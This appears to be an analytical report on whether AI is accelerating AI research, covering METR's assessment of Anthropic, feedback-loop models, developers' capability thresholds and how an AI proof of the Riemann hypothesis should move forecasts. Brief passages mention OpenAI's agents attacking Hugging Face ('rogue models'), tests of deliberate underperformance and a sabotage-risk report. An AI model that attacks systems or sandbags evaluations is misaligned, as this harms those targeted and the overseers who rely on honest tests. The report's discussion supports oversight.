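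METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic's evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that the company's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the risk from automated research. METR was also unimpressed by informal polls in which Anthropic employees said in October that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

METR's main reservation about its estimate is that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement. The index could rise twice as fast while research taste and judgment improved no faster than before. The solved problems have the same limitation. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster by comparison.

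Anthropic's research began to accelerate in late 2025, before AI had solved any of the famous open problems. So AI could speed up research considerably before it could prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's staff told METR that research there advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions.

### Faster tasks, slower projects

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so speeding up those tasks can make it at most five times faster.

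The same calculation can be applied to Anthropic's 26%. If the tasks Claude led used to take 26% of the time, and Claude did them instantly, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (100/74). METR's guess implies a larger effect. If both figures are roughly right, much of the gain must come from work that people still lead with Claude's help, which is also how the staff described it.

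Experiments often slow the remaining work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on R&D in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training of its products. An AI system might write the code for an experiment in a minute, but the processors take just as long to run it. The system might need fewer experiments if it chose better ones, but an attempt to measure how far researchers can replace experiments with more thinking was inconclusive.

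Better algorithms may also be useless without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which an AI system's capability equals *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* measures the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing power used for training. With *T* fixed at 10, improving *A* from 5 to 10 doubles the capability from 50 to 100, but improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless *T* also increases.

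Other gains disappear because the extra output is less valuable than it looks. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that people thought AI made them about 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One reason is that people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. METR's *Notes* also report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing code changes that recent AI agents wrote for a popular benchmark.

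### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

More capable AI can help researchers find better algorithms, which in turn make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if this loop could keep progress accelerating even if the number of researchers, computing power and all other outside inputs stayed the same. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee this, because new ideas may become harder to find more quickly than AI gets better at finding them.

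They measure AI capability with the ECI. On past data, a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index. They also estimate that, over the long run, 1% more research effort improves algorithms by about 1%, since both have roughly tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point raises research output by about 15%. A 1% improvement in algorithms would then raise research output by about 1% (0.065 × 15%), which would improve algorithms by about another 1%.

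They estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The table repeats this calculation for other gains, with the first two rows using METR's survey. The strength of the loop is 6.5 times the gain per point.

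| Total gain in research output | Gain per point | Strength of the loop | Eventual effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.1% | 0.14 | 1.2 times as fast |
| 2 times | 4.4% | 0.29 | 1.4 times as fast |
| 4 times | 9.1% | 0.59 | 2.4 times as fast |
| 10 times | 15.5% | 1.0 | Accelerates without outside help |

The last column adds up the rounds of improvement. At a strength of 0.59, an initial improvement leads to a second one 0.59 times as large, then a third 0.59² times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 times the first. A loop can therefore double the pace of progress even if it can't sustain an acceleration. METR's finding is compatible with a loop that speeds up research considerably and then levels off.

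In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. It would need to be about 7 times stronger given the 1.4-fold gain in the first row, but only 1.7 times stronger given the fourfold gain. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from different estimates of how much AI adds to research, which nobody has measured well. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also point out that research output rises by less than researchers' productivity, because research needs experiments as well as labour.

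An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. In early 2025, the evidence that AI helped engineers at all was inconclusive. If the first eight points added nothing and the next eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point is probably growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote that there was no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks.

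Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes Naam's other arguments. Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, and that diminishing returns mean further acceleration will require far more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress had accelerated. METR's report is now evidence against that last point, at least at Anthropic, but not against the other two. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each further step has cost more than the one before.

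Dwarkesh Patel, also quoted by Noahpinion, takes the opposite view. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics AI now excels at, because both reward enormous persistence in collecting easy gains that people have missed. This may well be true of some AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, leading to "growth spurts". A program that already runs at half a chip's maximum speed can only become twice as fast, so rapid progress on it must soon stop. The loop may also work only for checkable tasks, where AI can produce much of its own training data, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes. AI could then become much better at mathematics and at optimizing code without improving as fast elsewhere.

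### Would anyone notice in time?

Measures of the pace of progress lag behind the research. A better training method affects benchmark scores only after a company has used it to train a model, and outsiders may not see those scores until the company releases the model months later. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a feedback loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without such a loop. So the flat public record of August doesn't rule out that the loop was already getting stronger inside the companies.

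The same delay also limits how fast the loop can run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time one loop takes the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinitely fast on a fixed date unless this time rapidly shrinks towards zero. As long as each new generation of AI takes months to train, progress can be very fast but not instantaneous. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

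## Do the results count toward the developers' risk thresholds?

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI research, and on 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met one. None of them defines these thresholds in terms of mathematical proofs, so a model can't cross one just by solving an open problem. But a developer that places a model below a threshold needs reasons to think the model is too weak, and a famous proof by the model may refute one of those reasons.

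### How the developers define their thresholds

| Developer and level | What has to be true | What defines it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Whose work it can do |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | What it can do, or how much progress speeds up |
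| Anthropic, first route | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Whose work it can replace |
| Anthropic, second route | AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because of automated research | How much progress speeds up |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | People have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | How much progress speeds up |
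| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Whose work it can replace |

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi explains that OpenAI tracks three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to deploy it.

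These definitions date from April 2025 and may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had mostly outlined in 2023.

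An open-problem result comes closest to counting under OpenAI's Critical level. A model that proves a theorem no person could prove is superhuman at one part of research. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for giving no criterion to distinguish a superhuman research scientist from a model with such a narrow superhuman ability. OpenAI presumably means a scientist who can do AI research, since it equates Critical with fully automated AI R&D. On that reading a proof would fall well short, but the wording allows other readings.

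Anthropic's second route has the most precise definition. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July defines a doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year developers train with three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently. Together these are equivalent to a 9-fold (3 × 3) increase in computing power. Two normal years bring an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase, so progress has doubled if that happens in one year. Making every researcher twice as productive might not be enough, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its results. Anthropic clarified this in April, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could mean doubling either the inputs or the results.

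Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't put a number on "substantially", so whether a model has reached the acceleration level depends on the company's judgment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April version, calls it an improvement but objects to its continued reliance on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders. Google recommends weaker security for a model at the acceleration level than for one at the automation level, partly because it expects an acceleration to come from whole systems of models and workflows, which a thief couldn't get by stealing one model.

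### Anthropic's decision of 10 November

Anthropic disclosed its decision in the prospectus for its stock market launch. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened to it and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that it still hadn't found that any current model exceeded the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

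The policy allows this, because Anthropic can meet the threshold by the second route if it either observes or expects a doubling. The decision is also compatible with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report published a day earlier on how Anthropic tested the model and what it found. Anthropic wrote there that it didn't consider this particular model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model didn't seem close to replacing its researchers.

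Neither reason in the prospectus is a solved problem. The Riemann hypothesis can't have played a part, because Alpöge and Claude had their breakthrough on 15 November, five days after the filing. Earlier mathematical results may have contributed indirectly, since Anthropic's index of progress consists of easily checked tasks. Outsiders can't tell how much they contributed, because Anthropic didn't allow METR to publish its forecasts for future models.

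Informed people have also drawn different conclusions from the evidence about pace. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations lean towards thinking that the models hadn't. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, concluded from METR's later assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November. The plausible range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3, so measurement can't settle whether it exceeds 2.

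Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop development. The company plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by both people and models. An outside reviewer must see the full text of any significantly redacted risk report that covers a model above the threshold. Anthropic has promised to delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, but only while it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the filing, it said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

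OpenAI's major threshold decision this autumn was about cybersecurity. The company announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in that area, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. On AI research, OpenAI has said that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in September is more relevant to its High level, which requires a good assistant rather than an independent scientist.

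Outsiders have had little opportunity to check OpenAI's judgment on this. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked area in the GPT-5.5 system card without an external evaluator. Outside organizations had tested the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and whether it deliberately underperformed in tests. The essay argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the developers have a commercial interest in the answer.

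### What a proof can change

Solving a famous open problem is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to cross a risk threshold. A model could prove the Riemann hypothesis without speeding up AI research or making any researcher replaceable. And Anthropic's research began to accelerate before AI had solved any famous open problem.

But a proof can be evidence against a developer's claim that its model is below a threshold. Google considers a model acceptable if it reaches none of the framework's levels, reasoning that such a model shouldn't have the abilities to contribute substantially to severe harm. When Google updates a model, it checks for meaningful new abilities that could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks, and assesses the model again if it finds any. A solution to an open problem could easily be evidence of such abilities without showing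 that the model had reached any level.

Google also sets *alert thresholds*, which are meant to warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It can base these on test results, expert opinion and other information, so it could use a mathematical result for this without changing its framework.

Anthropic has acted on this kind of doubt before. Until February 2026, its policy had a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. So it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

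OpenAI did something similar for cybersecurity in early August, when it announced after worrying test results that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber abilities. It paused part of its work on the model, ran more tests, and by September had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, it would have acted several weeks later. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites the preliminary evidence, along with the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, as a reason to strengthen safeguards throughout training.

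The attack had already led outsiders to question OpenAI's classification of its models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that if the attack didn't reach the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold works. The same article included the view that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control over a computer's operating system. Wildeford's demand seems to me a reasonable middle position, since OpenAI could have kept its classification but owed people an explanation. A proof gives a weaker reason to demand an explanation about AI research, because hacking a company directly demonstrates cyber ability, while a proof tests only some of the skills that AI research needs.

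### A safety argument before and after November

Suppose a developer gives this argument for placing its model below an AI research threshold:

1. To automate AI research, a model has to sustain long, original reasoning.
2. This model can't do that.
3. So it can't automate AI research.

In January 2026, the second step was easy to defend because most of the open problems AI had solved were elementary. The unit distance disproof in May and OpenAI's long Navier–Stokes run in September each made it harder to defend. After the Riemann proof, no developer of a comparable model could state the second step so flatly.

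The developer could try to save the argument by making a narrower claim about the model.

| Claim about the model | Evidence against it from open problems | Does it still hold in December? |
|---|---|---|
| It can't sustain long, original reasoning | The Riemann proof and the Navier–Stokes run | No |
| It can't do so without an expert's guidance | The Navier–Stokes run, if OpenAI's account is right | Doubtful |
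| It can't judge which experiments to run or what they show | None | Perhaps, but the best evidence comes from older models |

The Riemann proof only slightly weakens the second claim, because Alpöge guided Claude for six weeks. The third claim is about work that has no close equivalent in mathematics. It rests on evidence like the two papers that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for Kirgis and colleagues, which failed mostly because of poor judgment.

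Losing one premise can greatly weaken a safety argument even if the others are as strong as before. Suppose the developer was 95% sure that its model couldn't sustain long, original reasoning and 80% sure that it lacked research judgment. If the two abilities are independent, the chance that the model had both was 5% × 20% = 1%. Once it is clear that the model can sustain such reasoning, the chance rises to 20%, even with no new evidence about its judgment. These figures are invented, and the real abilities are probably not independent. Automating AI research may also require other abilities, so the chance that the model could do it is at most 20% in this example.

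The model in this example is probably still below the threshold, so the developer would be wrong to declare that it had crossed. But a developer that was comfortable with a 1% chance that the model had crossed might not be comfortable with 20%. It should now test the model's research judgment, for example by giving it unpublished research questions and having outside experts grade the papers, before letting it run large research projects with little supervision. Such projects seemed safe only because of the old argument.

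A proof matters much less if the developer never relied on such a premise. In August, Anthropic based its argument partly on measurements of how fast its models were improving, which one more theorem hardly changes. How much a mathematical result should worry a developer therefore depends on why the developer thought its model was safe.

### Headlines and hindsight

One objection to using open-problem results is that thresholds would then depend on publicity. Companies choose which results to announce, and a problem's fame doesn't reliably indicate how much its solution has in common with AI research. The timing of announcements can also mislead. Under a rule triggered by OpenAI's August announcement, people would have focused on its new model and overlooked that Claude Fable, which was already available, could solve several of the same problems.

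Requiring expensive safeguards after a famous proof would also give companies a reason to avoid famous problems or keep their solutions secret. If people decide whether a result is important only after it is announced, they can always find a reason to dismiss it, as Aaronson complains that sceptics do.

These are good reasons not to treat a proof as crossing a threshold. They are weaker reasons not to test a model after it produces one, because an unnecessary test is much less disruptive than an unnecessary pause. A developer can also reduce the arbitrariness by writing down in advance which abilities its safety argument assumes the model lacks, and which results would show that the model has them.

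But developers who wait until they can measure an acceleration may act too late. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold requires progress to be five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. If several months means three, then by the time OpenAI can confirm the acceleration, models will have made as much progress as they would have in 15 months at the 2024 pace. The other test, a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning, but only if OpenAI can recognize such a system.

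Anthropic's experience suggests this worry is realistic. METR says the company may have crossed its threshold by 15 July. If it did, almost four months passed before the announcement, which at twice the usual pace is nearly eight months of normal progress. The speed also surprised people who follow the field closely. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

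Anthropic can avoid some of this delay because its policy lets it act on what it expects. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Zinner points out that Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. ETV Bharat quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish promising on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against its policy. A Lean proof that solves an open problem is easier to check than Anthropic's expectations, but it provides little evidence about the pace of AI research.

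### Proposals for earlier triggers

Several recent proposals would make developers act before anyone has measured a large acceleration. OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI hasn't said exactly where the limit should be or how a developer would pass the check.

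To judge when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model consistently gives the word that actually comes next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely words. A better model might give it a probability of 1/6, for a perplexity of 6. thezvi reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time. (A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had further training for particular tasks.)

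Every base model has a perplexity score, so perplexity is harder to cherry-pick for publicity than a solved problem. But it measures AI research ability no more directly than a proof does. A slight improvement in predicting text doesn't show whether a model has also become better at choosing experiments, so OpenAI is right to want other tests as well.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will start with 14 days and may increase this later. The wait would apply to every new frontier model without anyone having to judge what it can do, so a company couldn't avoid it by arguing that its model is too weak. It would also give evaluators some time to test a model before the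 developer uses it to help build its successor, although 14 days is not long for tests of research judgment.

Anthropic also says in its policy that it may make sense to add thresholds that a model would reach earlier, or that are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards attached. OpenAI has called for international standards that would include shared definitions of high-quality evidence. Developers could use either idea to give open-problem results a modest, well-defined role.

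For example, developers could agree to run every new model on a benchmark like FrontierMath Erdős. If a model solved several problems that earlier models had failed on under the same conditions, its developer would have to repeat its AI research tests before using the model more widely in its own research.

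## How far should the results move a forecast?

Suppose a forecaster thought in October 2026 that full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 had a 30% chance. Then Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The forecaster can use Bayes' rule to work out how far the forecast should now move, but the hardest part is judging how much more likely the proof was if automation is coming by then than if it isn't.

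The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A 30% chance means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. New evidence changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here, the hypothesis is that full automation arrives by the end of 2028. If an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 was twice as probable in futures where that happens as in futures where it doesn't, the ratio is 2. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.43 by 2 gives new odds of 0.86, which is a probability of 0.86/1.86, or 46%.

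| Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 30% |
| 1.2 | 0.51 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.71 | 63% |

The first row matters because people easily confuse the ratio with how surprising the result was. If the proof had a 2% chance in both kinds of future, it was very surprising, but the ratio is still 1, so the forecast should stay at 30%.

A prediction market on P versus NP gives an example of a large ratio. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. thezvi quotes a remark that traders raised the chance of a resolution before 2028 from 5% to over 50% within a week. That moved the odds from 1:19 to at least 1:1, so the traders behaved as if the ratio was at least 19. He calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic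 relative of P versus NP, came out the same week and probably explain part of the rise.

Applying the same factor of 19 to the forecast about AI research would raise it from 30% to 89%. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much less direct evidence about AI research than about P versus NP. P versus NP is another well-posed math problem, so a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis has shown much of the skill needed to solve it.

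### Transfer, guidance and selection

The size of the ratio depends first on whether skill at proofs carries over to AI research. Suppose the chance of an AI proof by the end of 2026 was 5% in futures without early automation. If the same abilities drive both achievements, the chance might have been 20% in futures with early automation, for a ratio of 4. If they share only some general progress in AI, it might have been 6%, for a ratio of 1.2. (These chances, like the others in this section's examples, are invented.)

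A forecaster can update without settling that dispute. Most of the evidence on transfer fits the weaker link better, so they might give the stronger link a weight of one quarter. The chance of a proof in futures with early automation is then 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 6% = 9.5%. Dividing this by 5%, the chance in futures without early automation, gives a ratio of 1.9, which raises a 30% forecast to 45%.

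Alpöge's guidance lowers the forecast. Claude produced the proof with an exceptional number theorist, and such a pair had a better chance than Claude alone, even in a future where AI can't do research unsupervised. If the guidance raises the two chances of a proof from 9.5% and 5% to 13% and 10%, the ratio falls to 1.3 and the forecast to 36%. If Alpöge's prompts contained little mathematics, the forecaster would have to undo most of this correction.

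Selective reporting can remove nearly all of a success's value as evidence. Suppose a system is either strong, with a 2% chance of solving any given problem, or weak, with a 0.5% chance. If someone picks a single problem in advance and the system solves it, that success is four times as likely from a strong system as from a weak one. If a company instead tries 700 problems and announces only that the system has solved at least one, the ratio is close to 1, because a strong system would almost certainly solve at least one and a weak system would do so 97% of the time.

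Reporting the failures restores the missing information. Suppose the company reports that it solved exactly four of the 700 problems. A strong system should have solved about 14 and a weak one 3.5, and four successes are roughly 150 times as probable from the weak system. That is powerful evidence against a strong system, but the same four successes can be mild evidence for one if the forecaster doesn't know how many problems the system failed to solve.

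Selection affects the Riemann hypothesis less than most results, because people had named it in advance. It still has some effect, because Anthropic had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in August, OpenAI had run its agents on every open Millennium problem, and the public would have heard about whichever one was solved.

### Results a forecaster already expected

If a forecaster was confident that a result would come, its arrival can't justify a large increase in their forecast of early automation. Suppose they gave the proof an 80% chance and early automation a 30% chance. Even if the proof was certain in every future with early automation, those futures would make up only 30%/80% = 37.5% of the futures with a proof, so the forecast can't rise above that. A forecaster who gave the proof a 10% chance faces no such limit, but may not need to raise their forecast much.

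An expected result moves a forecast much more when it fails to appear than when it arrives. Suppose a proof had a 95% chance of arriving in futures with early automation and a 70% chance in the others. If the proof arrives, the forecast of early automation rises from 30% to 37%. If it doesn't, the forecast drops to 7%. The rise is smaller because the proof is more likely to arrive than not, and the two changes must average to zero when weighted by their probabilities.

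In December 2024, Yudkowsky advised people to feel the shock of an AI proof in advance, because if the news is bound to come, only its date is informative. A few days later, thezvi extended the advice to account for timing. He told readers to feel the shock at once, undo a little of it whenever the expected date moved further away, and save some for the day when the wait suddenly dropped to zero.

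He says he passed the test in November, which most people can't claim. He felt only a small jolt and mostly didn't change his forecast, because earlier advances in mathematics had already caused most of the change. The timing of this proof did surprise him, but that is compatible with a small update if he thought he learned little about AI research from the date that he hadn't learned from the October results. This is still his own account, given after the event.

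A week before Alpöge's announcement, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, still predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved in 2035. In July the predicted date had been in the 2040s. Many Metaculus users don't revise their forecasts often, so thezvi assumes that they really expected a solution somewhat before 2035, but not nearly as early as 2026. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, had interviewed them.

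Mathematicians were no better at predicting the result. Thirty-five days before the announcement, Terence Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and guessed "maybe 2050". OpenAI had by then published its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times (*AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*) that this earlier proof had been a colossal shock and the new one was "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, also describes a huge surprise, despite everything AI had done in mathematics that year.

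Claude was further off than any of them. When someone asked how likely a proof was within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and added that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. On reviewing the mistake, it decided that its biggest error was failing to treat the question itself as evidence. People seldom ask about a 40-day window for a problem from 1859 unless they have heard something.

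A few people did expect the proof. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won $200. In July 2026 a social media user called Myk published a story in which the hypothesis is proved on 21 November 2026, the day the Lean groups certified Alpöge's proof. The story also has Gödel's theorem being overturned the following February. With so many people making predictions, one of them was likely to come close.

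Tao had been right about a different result. Before 2026, he told Live Science in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI systems would sweep through thousands of conjectures and solve a great many, including a few famous ones. OpenAI's October release looks very much like what he predicted, so it should have moved his forecasts less than the Riemann proof did, even though it contained hundreds of results.

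### Why the hundredth solved problem adds little

The 372 results in the October release have a common cause, because they all came from one model that was good at proofs, and this was clear after the first few. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would treat each result as separate evidence and give an absurd forecast. Even a ratio of 1.1 per problem would multiply the odds by about 2.5 million billion, making full automation by 2028 all but certain.

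Suppose a model is either strong or weak at proofs. A strong model exists by now in 80% of the futures with early automation and 40% of the others. A strong model has a 20% chance of solving any given hard problem, and a weak model has a 2% chance. Someone picks the problems in advance, and the model solves all of them.

| Problems solved | Forecast if every result counts separately | Forecast if all results come from the same model |
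|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 45.8% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 46.1% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 46.2% |

In the last column, the ratio cannot exceed 80%/40% = 2. Solved problems can make the forecaster certain that the model is strong at proofs, but they can't make strength at proofs a better predictor of automated AI research. To go above 46%, the forecaster would need a different kind of evidence, such as a good AI research paper that an agent wrote on its own.

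The Riemann proof came from another company's model and was much harder than most of the October problems, so it may show an ability that those results didn't. But as evidence it still overlaps with them a great deal. For someone who had already taken the October results into account, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 seems reasonable, which would take a 30% forecast to 34%. Someone who hadn't taken any of the year's mathematical results into account might use a ratio of up to 2 for all of them together. A ratio of 4 would require a much closer link between proofs and AI research than anyone has demonstrated.

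Greenblatt reasoned similarly about new models. In Redwood Research's post on software tasks, he writes that Claude Opus 4.5 and its OpenAI rival had exceeded his expectations, but that this alone changed his forecast only slightly, since some models are bound to be better than expected. He changed it more when their successors exceeded expectations he had already raised.

Forecasters also influence each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community of people who fear existential risks from AI, whose warnings became far more urgent within a few weeks. For many of them, the most influential new evidence was METR's November report on Anthropic. If ten people shorten their forecasts after reading the same report, the public has gained only one piece of evidence,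 and Anthropic redacted the most important parts of this report.

### Underestimated in mathematics, or everywhere?

The Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was about nine years too late, but forecasts about AI can't generally be too late by that much. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will reach various milestones, used to expect a superhuman AI researcher in about 2030, and taking nine years off would put it in 2021. A surprise in mathematics would justify a big correction to forecasts of AI research only if it meant that people underestimate AI everywhere, and it might just mean that they underestimate AI in mathematics.

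There is some evidence for the second. METR's finding that AI has made Anthropic's progress perhaps 1.7 times as fast surprised people who already expected rapid progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. The finding did not surprise thezvi, who was surprised that so many others had not expected it. Greenblatt had also greatly underestimated how well AI would do on long software projects, but only on those that are easy to check.

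Evidence from messier work suggests slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. On OpenAI's internal tasks, the length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than predicted by either the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's measurements. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to judge success or failure, so forecasters who extrapolate from them overestimate what AI can do in a real workplace.

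Greenblatt noticed the same gap in the spring, but he thought tasks inside AI companies made only a two- or threefold difference and that the gap wasn't growing quickly. Naam says it grows every month. Naam's newer data deserve more weight on that point, though they include hardly any from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration.

AI's progress is uneven in other fields too. In October thezvi observed that AI writing again lagged behind AI mathematics, and people disagreed over whether this was because AI companies had barely tried to improve it. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reviews seven pieces of evidence from the year, including a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and AI's continuing struggle to run a business.

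So forecasters seem to have underestimated AI most where a program can check the answer, and to have overestimated it in some work where no program can. AI research contains both kinds of work, so the Riemann surprise is a much stronger reason to bring forward forecasts about optimizing code or running well-specified experiments than forecasts about choosing a research direction. It also matters whose forecast needs correcting, because the Metaculus users who expected a proof in 2035 are a different group from the AI Futures Project's staff, whose forecasts were already among the earliest.

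### Who changed a forecast, and why

| Forecaster (2026) | Forecast | Before | After | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, February and March | Full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 | About 15% | About 26% | Better models; long, easily checked software tasks |
| Hassabis, October | AGI | About 2030 | 2028 or 2029 | Partly the progress of AI agents |
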